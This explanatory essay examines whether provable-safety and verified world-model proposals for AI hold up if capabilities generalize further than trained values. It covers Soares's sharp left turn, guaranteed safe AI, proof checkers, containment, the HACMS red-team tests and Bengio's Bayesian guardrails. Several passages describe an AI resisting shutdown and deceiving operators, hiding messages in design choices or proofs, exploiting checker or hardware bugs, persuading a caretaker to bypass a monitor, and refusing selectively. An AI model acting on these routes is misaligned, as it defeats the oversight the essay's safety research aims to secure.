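# Do provable-safety and verified world-model proposals survive capability generalization?

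## What the proposals are and what problem they are meant to escape

Provable-safety proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) would have people act on an AI system's output only after a mathematical check shows that the output meets a written safety standard. They borrow from formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program or chip behaves as a precise description requires. Engineers already do this for processors and some aircraft controllers. The proposals would extend the practice to AI systems that nobody fully understands and to effects outside the computer.

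The proposals respond to a doubt about training. Developers give today's models dispositions such as honesty and obedience largely by rewarding some behaviours over others, and they can observe the result only in the situations they think to test. Nobody knows whether these trained values will hold once a much more capable system meets situations unlike any in its training. A proof seems to avoid this problem, because a valid proof stays valid regardless of who or what wrote it.

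### Why abilities might outrun trained values

The capability generalization problem is the claim that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations further than its trained values will. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made an influential version of this claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains systems in video games and simulations to pursue goals their operators describe in English. The systems let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as any others. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system starts to generalize far beyond its training, well enough to master physics or bioengineering. What it learned about sound reasoning still works, but its training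 to accept shutdown does not, and it begins to resist, using deception where that is useful.

Soares explains the asymmetry with an "attractor well". Many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, which rest on a simple logical structure, much as every sum rests on the laws of arithmetic. Training of almost any kind therefore pulls a system towards competence. But a competent system could have many different goals, and no comparable force pulls those goals towards what the designers wanted. Competence also puts pressure on existing restrictions. A system with nearly any goal has a reason to keep running, so its own planning works against a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

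Soares draws an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for reproductive success through hunger and sexual desire, because they could not have reasoned about reproductive success itself. When humans became able to reason about it, they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms. Soares calls the corresponding moment in AI the "sharp left turn". He thinks general intelligence of the kind that separates humans from chimpanzees would be enough to bring it about, without the AI having to rewrite itself.

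A later essay written at the company Goodfire AI, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, makes the argument in terms of feedback and relies much less on evolution. Errors of ability eventually cause practical failures. For example, if flawed data teaches a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2, some code will fail or a bridge calculation will come out wrong, and a capable model will track down the error. No such failure occurs if flawed data teaches a model to value both being nice and making people dependent on it. The model may notice the second desire, but whether it tries to change that desire depends on what it already wants. That leaves only the trainers to correct errors of value, and only while they are supervising the model.

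Quintin Pope (2023) disputes the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that the human case is not evidence that AI capabilities will leap suddenly. Beren Millidge (2024) argues for the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, and notes that the reward models used in training are often far smaller and easier to train than the models whose outputs they score.

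There is little direct evidence, and most of these arguments were made about systems that did not yet exist. One recent experiment does measure how far a trained disposition generalizes. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One version read 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, another read as many about AIs that misbehave, and a third read neither. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, and ended with similar general abilities. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. On most tests of realistic conversation, the first two scored about the same. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

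So this disposition did not generalize far. But the result is preliminary, and OpenAI tried only one set of documents and left out the safety training that a released model would receive. Alignment scores also rose on nearly all the conversation tests during the reinforcement learning, which Soares's critics might cite in their favor. This would not persuade Soares, who predicted in 2022 that systems would improve on such measures before the turn and that the improvement would be falsely reassuring. He concedes that this makes his view hard to test in advance. A method that works without relying on trained values would appeal to anyone who does not want safety to depend on who is right in this dispute.

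### What counts as guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of such a method. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers to warn of catastrophic risk. One of their concerns, which Soares also stresses, is that a system may fail to take on a goal even when its designers have specified it correctly. They do not think testing can settle whether a system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. A system that could recognize a test might also behave well only during the test.

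Guaranteed safe AI refers to designs that combine an AI system with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable. The verifier either establishes that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model or bounds the probability that it does. When the verifier can produce a proof, it issues a proof certificate that others can check for themselves.

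The definition sets three conditions:

- The specification must encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier must supply a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof qualifies, and so does a bound on a probability or a guarantee that holds in the limit of unlimited computation.
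- The world model must cover every potential future effect of the AI and its environment that matters to the specification. Where feasible it should err on the side of caution by allowing for more than will actually happen.

An appendix gives the same idea in symbols. A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed and done so far. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because a modeller may know several things a person could do but have no basis for saying how likely each one is. The specification assigns each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nothing forbidden happens. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

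Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that their approach does not depend on how developers produced the core AI system, which may remain entirely uninterpretable. This independence is how the design is meant to escape the capability generalization problem. Soares did not regard it as an escape. In a footnote to the 2022 essay, he calls the search for provable guarantees about such systems "silly" and says he would be content to call a human-level AI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The two sides thus disagree about what is attainable as well as about method.

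The definition covers proposals of widely varying ambition. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each would give if it worked. The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. At level 1, the world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 3, it consists of causal models with explicit probabilities, perhaps drafted by machine learning, which human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires a specification that holds in every possible world, which is realistic only for rather narrow properties. A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

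The specification ladder runs from level 0 to level 7. Level 2 is a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. Level 3 is a hand-written formal rule for a limited property, such as a robot not colliding with anything. Level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts. Most of what people mean by safety falls between levels 3 and 7, even a request as simple as "a chatbot should never give harmful advice." Formalizing that request would require a definition of harm and a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on what happens after someone follows it.

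"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. Level 6 is a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever, so it guarantees little after any finite time. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered when the search stops. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes the case of a proof that failure cannot occur in the model. According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Many of its authors do not insist on outright proof, and Bengio in particular favours probability bounds taken over many candidate world models.

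The ladders matter for the argument because the components can be at different levels. A level 9 verifier can work with a level 1 world model, and the result would be a rigorous statement about a simulator that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand for systems that deal with human users, economies or ecosystems, so machine learning would have to supply it. They also note that many learning methods are prone to confident errors in novel situations, which would be an ordinary generalization failure in the world model.

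### What a proof relative to a model establishes

A small example shows what such a guarantee contains. Suppose that a controller must keep the water in a tank at or below 100 centimetres. Once a minute it reads a level sensor, then opens or shuts an inlet valve. The world model consists of four assumptions:

- An open valve raises the level by at most 3 centimetres a minute.
- A shut valve lets nothing in.
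- People may draw off any amount of water at any time.
- The sensor is never wrong by more than 1 centimetre.

The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. The controller, which may be a neural network of unknown design, opens the valve only when the sensor shows 95 or less.

The proof has two cases. If the sensor shows 95 or less, the true level is at most 96, and a minute later it is at most 99. If the sensor shows more than 95, the valve is shut and the level cannot rise, so a level that was within the limit stays within it. A tank that starts at or below 100 therefore never exceeds 100 under any pattern of use. Testing could not establish this, because testers can try only some patterns of use, and only for a limited time.

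The proof does not show that the four assumptions are true. Suppose limescale jams the sensor at 80 when the water is at that level. The controller holds the valve open, and if nobody draws water, the level can pass 100 in the seventh minute. Rain falling into an open tank would also defeat the guarantee. These are model errors, differences between the world model and the world that matter to the specification. The definition's third condition is meant to prevent them, and an engineer could meet it by adding rain and faulty sensors to the model. The proof would then fail for this controller, and the engineer would know that the system needs a second sensor or an overflow pipe.

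The specification can be wrong even when the model is perfect. A controller that never opens the valve satisfies the specification but leaves the building without water. This is a specification gap, a difference between what the specification requires and what its writers meant.

Model error can be quantified, within limits. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification for *n* steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per minute, the guaranteed probability over a year (525,600 minutes) is about 59%. With ε at one in a billion, it is about 99.95%. The logic of the proof is the same in both cases. The difference comes entirely from ε, which somebody has to estimate from evidence about valves, sensors and weather.

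### Verifying weights, actions or artefacts

Discussions of "proving an AI safe" often conflate proofs about three different things. One is the network's weights, the numbers set by training. In the tank example, one could prove that the network outputs "shut" for every reading above 95. Researchers can already prove properties of this kind for some networks. Such a proof covers every input in the stated range, including those that never came up in training. But it only shows what the network outputs, and one still needs the model of the tank to conclude that "shut" keeps the floor dry. It also requires proving something about the most complicated part of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and they suspect that a model of the world will often be easier to make intelligible than a policy for acting in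 it.

Alternatively, one can verify each action instead of the network. A monitor between the network and the valve blocks any command to open the valve while the sensor shows more than 95. Even a faulty or hostile network then cannot raise the level past the limit, provided the valve is its only means of affecting the tank. This arrangement, in which no output takes effect until the verifier approves it, is the core of guaranteed safe AI as the 2024 paper presents it. It needs a world model good enough to predict the consequences of every action it lets through, and a safe fallback for when it blocks an action. A shut valve is harmless for a while, but a self-driving car cannot switch off its controller on a motorway, so the paper calls for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state.

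The remaining option is to verify an artefact that the AI produces. The AI writes a short control program and a proof that the program keeps the level within the limit. Engineers check the proof and install the program, and the AI has no further part in running the tank. One of the paper's examples is translating software from C into Rust. The specification is that the new program does what the old one did and lacks certain kinds of security flaw, and the world model needs to contain little more than the permitted inputs and the attacker's powers. Another example is an AI that proposes geoengineering schemes to stabilize the climate. People could also inspect its output before using it, but the world model has to describe how the climate responds to interventions nobody has tried, and the specification has to define a healthy ecosystem.

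Both examples satisfy the same definition, but supplying the model and the specification is a very different task in each. The people doing it for the C program can write down nearly everything that matters. For the climate, they would have to rely on learned models, on concepts that are hard to define formally, and quite possibly on other AI systems to help with both. In both cases the argument may no longer depend on the trained values of the AI under test, but that leaves open which parts of the design still depend on something generalizing.

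## The case that a proof needs no trust in the AI's values

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have a short argument that the AI's trained values are not among the things that must generalize:

1. Finding a proof can take great ability, but checking a finished one only takes applying fixed rules.
2. A program small enough for people to understand completely can do the checking. It tests only whether each step follows the rules, so nobody can persuade or threaten it into accepting a bad proof.
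3. An untrusted AI of any ability can therefore do the search, because its aims make no difference to whether a proof is valid.
4. If people act only on results that the checker accepts, everything they act on meets the specification, relative to the world model.
5. The specification therefore holds, relative to the model, even if the AI's trained values fail to generalize.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of the research group Beneficial AI Research, make the boldest version of this argument in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Their proposal lets the AI write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, but never the proof checker, the small trusted program that accepts or rejects proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), who include Tegmark and Omohundro, call their own approach "agnostic" about how developers produce and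 contain the core AI.

### Why checking is cheaper than searching

A formal proof is a list of statements ending with the claim to be proved. Each statement must be a stated assumption or follow from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. A checker goes down the list and rejects the proof at the first line that breaks a rule. This requires no understanding of why the proof works. Tegmark and Omohundro's example is Metamath, a system for formal mathematics with a checker written in 300 lines of Python. It can check any proof in the set theory that underlies mainstream mathematics, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

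Finding a proof is harder than checking one, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. Suppose for simplicity that a proof is a string of 100 binary symbols. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such strings, but a checker can read any one of them in about 100 steps. If a searcher guesses a useful halfway statement, it can look for two proofs of length 50 instead, which leaves at most about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ candidates. A more capable AI is better at guessing these statements, so it will find proofs that a weaker one misses, and the same 300 lines of code can check the work of both.

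This is why the argument appeals to people who expect an AI's abilities to improve faster than its values. Most methods of oversight become harder as an AI becomes more capable, but a more capable AI can supply more proofs without adding to the work of checking each line. Training can also reward proving without human judgement, because the checker marks every attempt. Errors in proving are therefore corrected automatically, whereas errors of value are not, according to the Goodfire AI essay.

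The checker also differs from a human reviewer, whom a clever AI might deceive or bribe, and from an AI reviewer, whose trained values might fail. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) contrasted proof in the weak sense of "persuading some judge" with proof that the laws of physics make a harm impossible. A checker can't establish the stronger kind by itself, because the assumptions must also describe the physics correctly, as the jammed sensor in the water tank showed.

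The second step of the argument assumes that the checker has no bugs. An AI searching for strings that the checker will accept could find a flaw in the checker instead of a proof, and this becomes more likely the harder it searches. So the checker has to be small for safety as well as convenience. People can closely inspect a 300-line checker, and they can run the same proof through other checkers written by separate teams.

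### Containment: the artefact leaves and the AI stays

David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, until recently directed Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explained the programme's approach by comparing an unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers put inside a containment vessel to get useful work out of it. The programme's researchers don't try to prove that the AI itself is safe.

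People first write down a problem in the language of the world model, with the criteria that a solution must meet. They put the AI in a sealed computing environment where it can write and run code but has no other access to the world. It produces an artefact, typically software, and a proof that the artefact meets the criteria. As with the tank's control program, people deploy the artefact only if the proof passes, while the AI stays in the sealed environment.

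The artefact may contain neural networks, but only small ones that each do one job, so that people can check what they do. The large network is used to develop them. A small network that only reads a water gauge has no general abilities to carry into new situations, so once it is installed there is little reason to ask whether its abilities will generalize further than its values.

Dalrymple also keeps the claims to be verified narrow. To protect people from an engineered disease, he would have the AI design a factory for protective masks and then verify that the factory makes only masks, rather than try to verify that a particular genetic sequence is harmless. The people hosting the factory would want to know, for example, that its robots cannot make drones.

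He expects both the best designs and the proofs that they work to be too complex for anyone to understand. People need to understand only the assumptions at the bottom of the proof, and for these he would use established science written out in explicit symbols. The proof can use the output of neural networks so long as it also shows that their errors are small. For instance, the equations of fluid flow are short but very hard to solve. If a network proposes a solution, however, it is much easier to check it by putting it back into the equations and measuring how nearly it satisfies them.

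This design resembles an older idea called boxing, in which developers limit the channels through which a powerful AI can affect the world. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, their design differs by requiring the AI's output to be formally verified before it is released. Dalrymple's version needs both restricted channels and verification, because verification matters only if nothing can leave by another route. He regards closing the other routes as the easy part. He still thinks the whole scheme is technically feasible, although he no longer expects governments and companies to adopt it as their main defence.

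### A single permitted answer

Proving that a design meets its criteria still leaves the AI a choice, because many designs may meet them equally well. It could use this choice to hide a message in the design, or to pick a version with a weakness that the criteria do not cover. A choice among *N* equally acceptable designs can carry log₂ *N* bits of information. Suppose a mask design has 1,000 measurements whose final decimal digit has no effect on performance. There are then 10¹⁰⁰⁰ equally good designs, and the choice among them can carry about 3,300 bits, enough for about 400 characters of text.

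Dalrymple's remedy is to pose problems that have only one correct answer. In his example of a mask, people specify the cost, weight and efficiency, then add a ranked list of perhaps fifty tiebreakers, many of which they do not care about for their own sake. These might include having the smoothest possible shape or the most uniform curvature. Among the designs that meet the requirements, only those that do best on the top tiebreaker remain. The next tiebreaker narrows these further, and so on until one design is left.

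The AI must supply that design with a proof that it is the only one. The proof must show that the design meets the requirements, and that every other design that meets them loses to it at the first tiebreaker where the two differ. This is much more than proving that a mask works, because the proof must cover every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. In the spare-digits example, a tiebreaker that picks the smallest value for each digit would reduce the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ designs to one and the 3,300 bits to zero.

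An AI that wants to help people and one that wants to harm them must then return the same mask, if they return one at all. This is the most convincing case for the idea that values need not generalize, because the AI's values cannot affect the content of an accepted answer. The AI can still decline to answer, but Dalrymple argues that this gives it no power, since withholding an answer does no harm.

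That is nearly right for a single problem. Over 20 problems, though, an AI that can answer or refuse each one can choose among about a million patterns, which amounts to 20 bits of information. It may also be able to choose when to answer, unless people release the answers on a fixed schedule. The AI could also hide a message in the proof, since a unique answer can have many proofs. To prevent this, the checker would have to read the proof inside the sealed environment and let only the design out. These leaks are small, and people can guard against them.

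Refusal matters more for usefulness. If the AI won't answer, people get no mask, so the scheme's benefits still depend on the AI's willingness to work. Selective refusal could also do damage once people rely on the answers.

A unique answer can also be a bad one. If the requirements do not mention toxicity and the best mask by the listed criteria sheds poisonous fibres, even a well-meaning AI has to return the poisonous mask. Dalrymple therefore limits the method to uses where people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard. He calls the requirement of a unique answer "quite restrictive".

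### Provably compliant systems, from the hardware up

Containment controls an AI whose operators want it controlled. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry about people who would deliberately run a dangerous AI, and about models whose weights anyone can download. They would therefore build checks into the machines through which any AI has to act. They call the result a provably compliant system, a term that covers any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. It has four layers, starting at the bottom:

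- Provably compliant hardware meets a specification of its own. A graphics processor might refuse to run any program that lacks an acceptable proof.
- Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy the specification. The computer scientist George Necula proposed the idea in 1998 for modest properties, such as a program never confusing one type of data with another.
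- Provable contracts control physical actions. Secure hardware in a drone or a DNA synthesizer checks that an action complies with the rules before the machine carries it out.
- Provable meta-contracts control how people create or change the other contracts, for example by requiring a particular kind of vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro apply the scheme to a terrorist group that wants an AI to design a deadly virus. The design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, and the processors would not run an uncertified program. If the group obtained a design anyway, the DNA synthesizer would not make it and the drones would not spread it. None of these checks depends on what the AI or its user is trying to do. But they must cover every machine that could design, make or spread the virus, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro call for a worldwide industry standard.

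People would write the specifications, with AI helping them to spot omissions. AI would discover the algorithms, write them as code and find the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, because their inner workings are too messy to verify easily. Instead, a network would learn a task, and what it had learned would then be converted into ordinary code. The network might write that code itself, or researchers could extract the algorithm with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network works internally. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a network may need human-level general intelligence before it can write out all it knows as code. If so, having networks write the code would become possible only after the AI it was meant to control already existed.

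The guarantee depends on the hardware, because a proof about a program assumes that the chip runs the program as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a hidden capacitor that opens a back door in a chip once a rarely used instruction has charged it enough. Their 2023 list of unsolved problems includes a formal framework for compliant hardware and proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack. Even with good detection, an attacker can disable a device by tampering with it if the device responds by erasing its secret keys.

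They also argue that only a proof is enough. If no proof of safety exists, they say, there must be some way to violate safety, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This is correct for a computer with a finite number of states, because either some reachable state breaks the rule or an exhaustive check of the states would prove that none does. But the check might take far too long for anyone to carry out, since a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. So failing to find a proof does not show that the system has a flaw. The argument also applies only to the machine as described, not to the chip with the extra capacitor.

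### HACMS: verified software under attack

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested part of the argument on real machines. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an optionally piloted helicopter.

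DARPA first gave a red team of professional penetration testers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The testers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the software was memory-safe, which defeats the many attacks that trick a program into misusing its own memory. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that any valid message it received would eventually affect the motors. The red team had another six weeks, again with the source code, and could not break in remotely.

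The next test comes closer to the case of an untrusted AI. The researchers added an unverified camera application that ran on Linux. They separated it from the flight-critical code using seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof that it keeps programs in their own partitions. They then gave the red team administrator access to the camera's partition, so it could run any code there. After six weeks the team had failed to get out of the partition or disrupt the vehicle. In one test it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight. The attack destroyed the camera application but did not affect the flight functions.

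In the final phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep a vehicle inside a set area. Neither malware loaded by a disloyal mechanic nor malware hidden in a camera module could make the helicopter leave that area. The guarantee did not depend on what the hostile code was meant to do, which is the property the supporters' argument requires for an AI.

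DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, adds that the red team attacked the helicopter while it was flying with two test pilots on board, and failed. The agency says nobody has hacked the system since. In 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, DARPA invited anyone at the DEF CON hacker convention to try to take over the quadcopter. Nobody succeeded, according to Ray Richards, a DARPA programme manager who co-wrote the 2017 paper. All these accounts come from people who ran or funded the programme, but the quadcopter's code is public, so outsiders can examine it.

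HACMS supports a narrower claim than the one about AI. The attackers were human and had no physical access to the vehicles, and the researchers assumed the hardware was correct. They also proved properties that people can state exactly, such as which messages the software will accept. These properties don't imply that a flight is a good idea, and an authorized operator could still give a terrible order. The proofs didn't replace testing either. DARPA says the red-team exercises exposed weaknesses that the builders could then fix.

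Fisher and colleagues also describe a search for errors in CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its translation of source code into machine instructions preserves the code's meaning. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, some of them in CompCert, after testing the compilers on randomly generated programs. The CompCert bugs were in its front end, which the proof did not then cover, and in its model of the hardware, which the proof assumed to be correct. After about six years of computer processing time, he had found none of the errors in CompCert's verified middle section that he had found in that section of every other compiler.

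### Which premises hold whatever the AI's ability

If the checker's rules are sound, no AI can produce a valid proof of something that does not follow from the assumptions, whatever the AI's abilities or values. Greater ability also cannot create a second answer to a problem that has only one. Neither premise depends on how training generalizes, and proponents are right to treat both as fixed.

The remaining premises are about the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people think it means. It includes the specification, the world model, the checker, the hardware and whatever stops people or machines from acting on unchecked results. A mistake in any of these may do no harm while the AI is too weak to find it. A weak designer might never come across the poisonous mask that the requirements fail to rule out, but a strong one would find it just by looking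 for the best score. A strong AI is also more likely to find a bug in the checker or a weakness in the chip that runs it.

Enforcement has the same problem. If an AI can persuade the caretaker to open a second tap, it can bypass the monitor on the tank's valve, and no proof about the valve covers that.

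## The case for probability bounds over many world models

A proof holds relative to one world model, but the evidence often fits several models that predict different outcomes. Yoshua Bengio's variant of guaranteed safe AI keeps all of these models and weights each by how well it explains the data. An AI system called a predictor uses them to estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Dalrymple and colleagues count this approach as guaranteed safe AI because their definition allows a probability distribution over world models.

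In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes a predictor with no goals or memory that only reports how probable one statement is given others. A separate, untrusted AI can propose the actions. Bengio and his co-authors call this design Scientist AI and set it out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, to develop it. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that leading models were developing deception and self-preservation. It has since reported that Canada and Germany committed up to $300 million.

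The estimate of harm doesn't depend on the agent's trained values. If those values fail to generalize, the agent may propose worse actions, but the guardrail will assess them like any others. The predictor, however, must give good estimates in situations nobody has seen before, and must not acquire goals of its own.

### Why the average is not a bound

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, it may approve a dangerous action because the correct member is outnumbered. It could instead use the highest estimate, which is at least as high as the correct member's. But then any member with a wild theory could veto any action, so the committee also has to consider how plausible each theory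 is.

Bayes' rule measures how plausible each hypothesis is. Each one starts with a prior probability, its weight before any data arrive. The rule multiplies this prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across all hypotheses. The new weight is the hypothesis's posterior probability.

Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant proposes to raise the pressure in a reactor. Three hypotheses about the reactor remain:

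| Hypothesis | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior × chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the vessel is sound | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
| B: it has a minor flaw | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| C: a seam is close to splitting | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the last column, about 0.5%, and nearly all of it comes from C. This average overstates the danger by a factor of about 5,000 if A is true and understates it by a factor of about 100 if C is true. It makes sense for someone who takes many unrelated gambles and cares about the total loss, but it is not an upper bound on the risk in the actual world.

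A cautious bound takes the highest chance of harm among the hypotheses that count as plausible, so how cautious it is depends on the test of plausibility. The bound is 50% if C counts as plausible and 0.1% if it doesn't. The lower figure is below the average, and with a threshold of 0.2%, a rule based on it would approve an action that a rule based on the average would block.

### Two theorems about the true risk

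Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that certain plausibility tests bound the true risk. Here h is a hypothesis, h* is the true one, D is the data so far, and x is the proposed action in its context. Both main results assume that the set of hypotheses is countable and that it includes h* with a prior above zero.

One result covers independent data, where every observation is a separate draw from the same fixed distribution. It also requires that no two hypotheses describe the same distribution. The guardrail selects the hypothesis h′ that maximizes

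P(h | D) × P(harm | x, h, D),

which is the last column of the table. After some finite number of observations, and with probability 1,

P(harm | x, h*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, h′, D).

The proof first shows that the posterior of h* tends to 1 as data accumulate, so from some point on, the posterior of h′ is no higher than that of h*. But h′ has the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, so its probability of harm must be at least as high as the true probability.

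This bound can hold long before the average becomes reliable. Suppose h* has a posterior of 0.4 and gives a 50% chance of harm, while two rivals have posteriors of 0.3 each and give no chance of harm. The average is 20%, but the rule selects h* and reports 50%. However, the theorem does not specify how many observations are enough, and nobody can tell from the data alone that h* has the highest posterior. In the reactor example, the rule selects C because it has the largest product.

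Independent data are also unrealistic for an AI whose actions change what it sees next. The other result lets each observation depend on everything before it. The posterior of h* may then never approach 1, but for any small δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times the prior P(h*).

If the data come from h*, Bayes' rule implies that 1/P(h* | D) never rises on average as data arrive. The proof uses this to show that 1/P(h* | D) has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. To see why, imagine a share whose price is 1/P(h* | D). If the chance were greater than δ, someone could buy the share at the start, sell it if the price reached that level, and make a profit on average, which is impossible if the price doesn't rise on average.

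The guardrail uses this fact by ranking the hypotheses from most to least probable. It admits a hypothesis if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than δ × P(h*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the list includes h* at every moment, and

P(harm | x, h*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, h, D) among the admitted hypotheses.

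This holds for all actions and at all times, with no minimum amount of data. It is the strongest part of the case for Bengio's variant, because an agent can change its behaviour completely without invalidating the bound, provided that h* describes the new behaviour too.

In the reactor example, C is on the list only if α is 0.01 or less. Setting α at 0.05 excludes C, but if the three hypotheses began with equal priors, the theorem then gives less than 85% confidence that the truth stays on the list. Setting α at 0.01 raises that confidence limit to 97%, but it also includes C and raises the bound to 50%.

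### The price of a guarantee

That drawback may be acceptable with only three hypotheses, but a general world model needs vastly more. A common prior assigns a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ to a hypothesis that takes *k* bits to write down. A true hypothesis of only 100 bits would have a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 99% confidence would require α to be below about 8 × 10⁻³³. The list would then include nearly every hypothesis that the data haven't refuted.

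A hypothesis can match the true one except that it predicts the next action will cause a disaster. If this exception takes 10 bits to describe, the altered hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the true hypothesis's prior probability. The data can't reduce that ratio, because both hypotheses predict the same past. The guardrail therefore admits the altered hypothesis and blocks the action. Similar exceptions exist for almost any action, so a guardrail with this guarantee might allow almost nothing.

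Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the AI. Demonstrations would refute the exceptions for actions the mentor takes, but people want advanced AI partly for actions that no mentor has tried.

An experiment in the 2024 paper shows the same trade-off on a small scale. An agent plays a slot machine with ten arms, each described by ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features add to an arm's average payout. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, and the agent updates their probabilities after each pull. If a single payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail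 they compared.

The guardrail based on the theorem for dependent data rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. For large α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

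The theorem gives no guarantee for most of these settings. Each hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. The experiment is consistent with the theorem, but it gives little evidence that the cautious bound is better than the average at settings where the agent can do useful work.

LawZero's later safety case uses the average. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the predictor estimates the posterior probability of harm, which averages over the hypotheses. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise this probability by more than a set threshold, which is kept low for caution. Using the average stops remote hypotheses from blocking answers on their own, but it also gives up the 2024 bound on the true risk.

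### Small risks over many steps

A threshold for single actions does not limit the total risk, because small chances of error add up over many actions. In the water tank example, the chance of model error was at most *e* per step, so the guarantee held over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is one in a million, the bound is about 0.99 after 10,000 steps and 0.37 after a million. An AI that acts 1,000 times a second takes a million steps in under 17 minutes. To keep the bound at 0.99 for a million steps, *e* would have to be about one in a hundred million. The real chance of safety may be much better than the bound, since many model errors do no harm, but we can't work out how much better from the bound.

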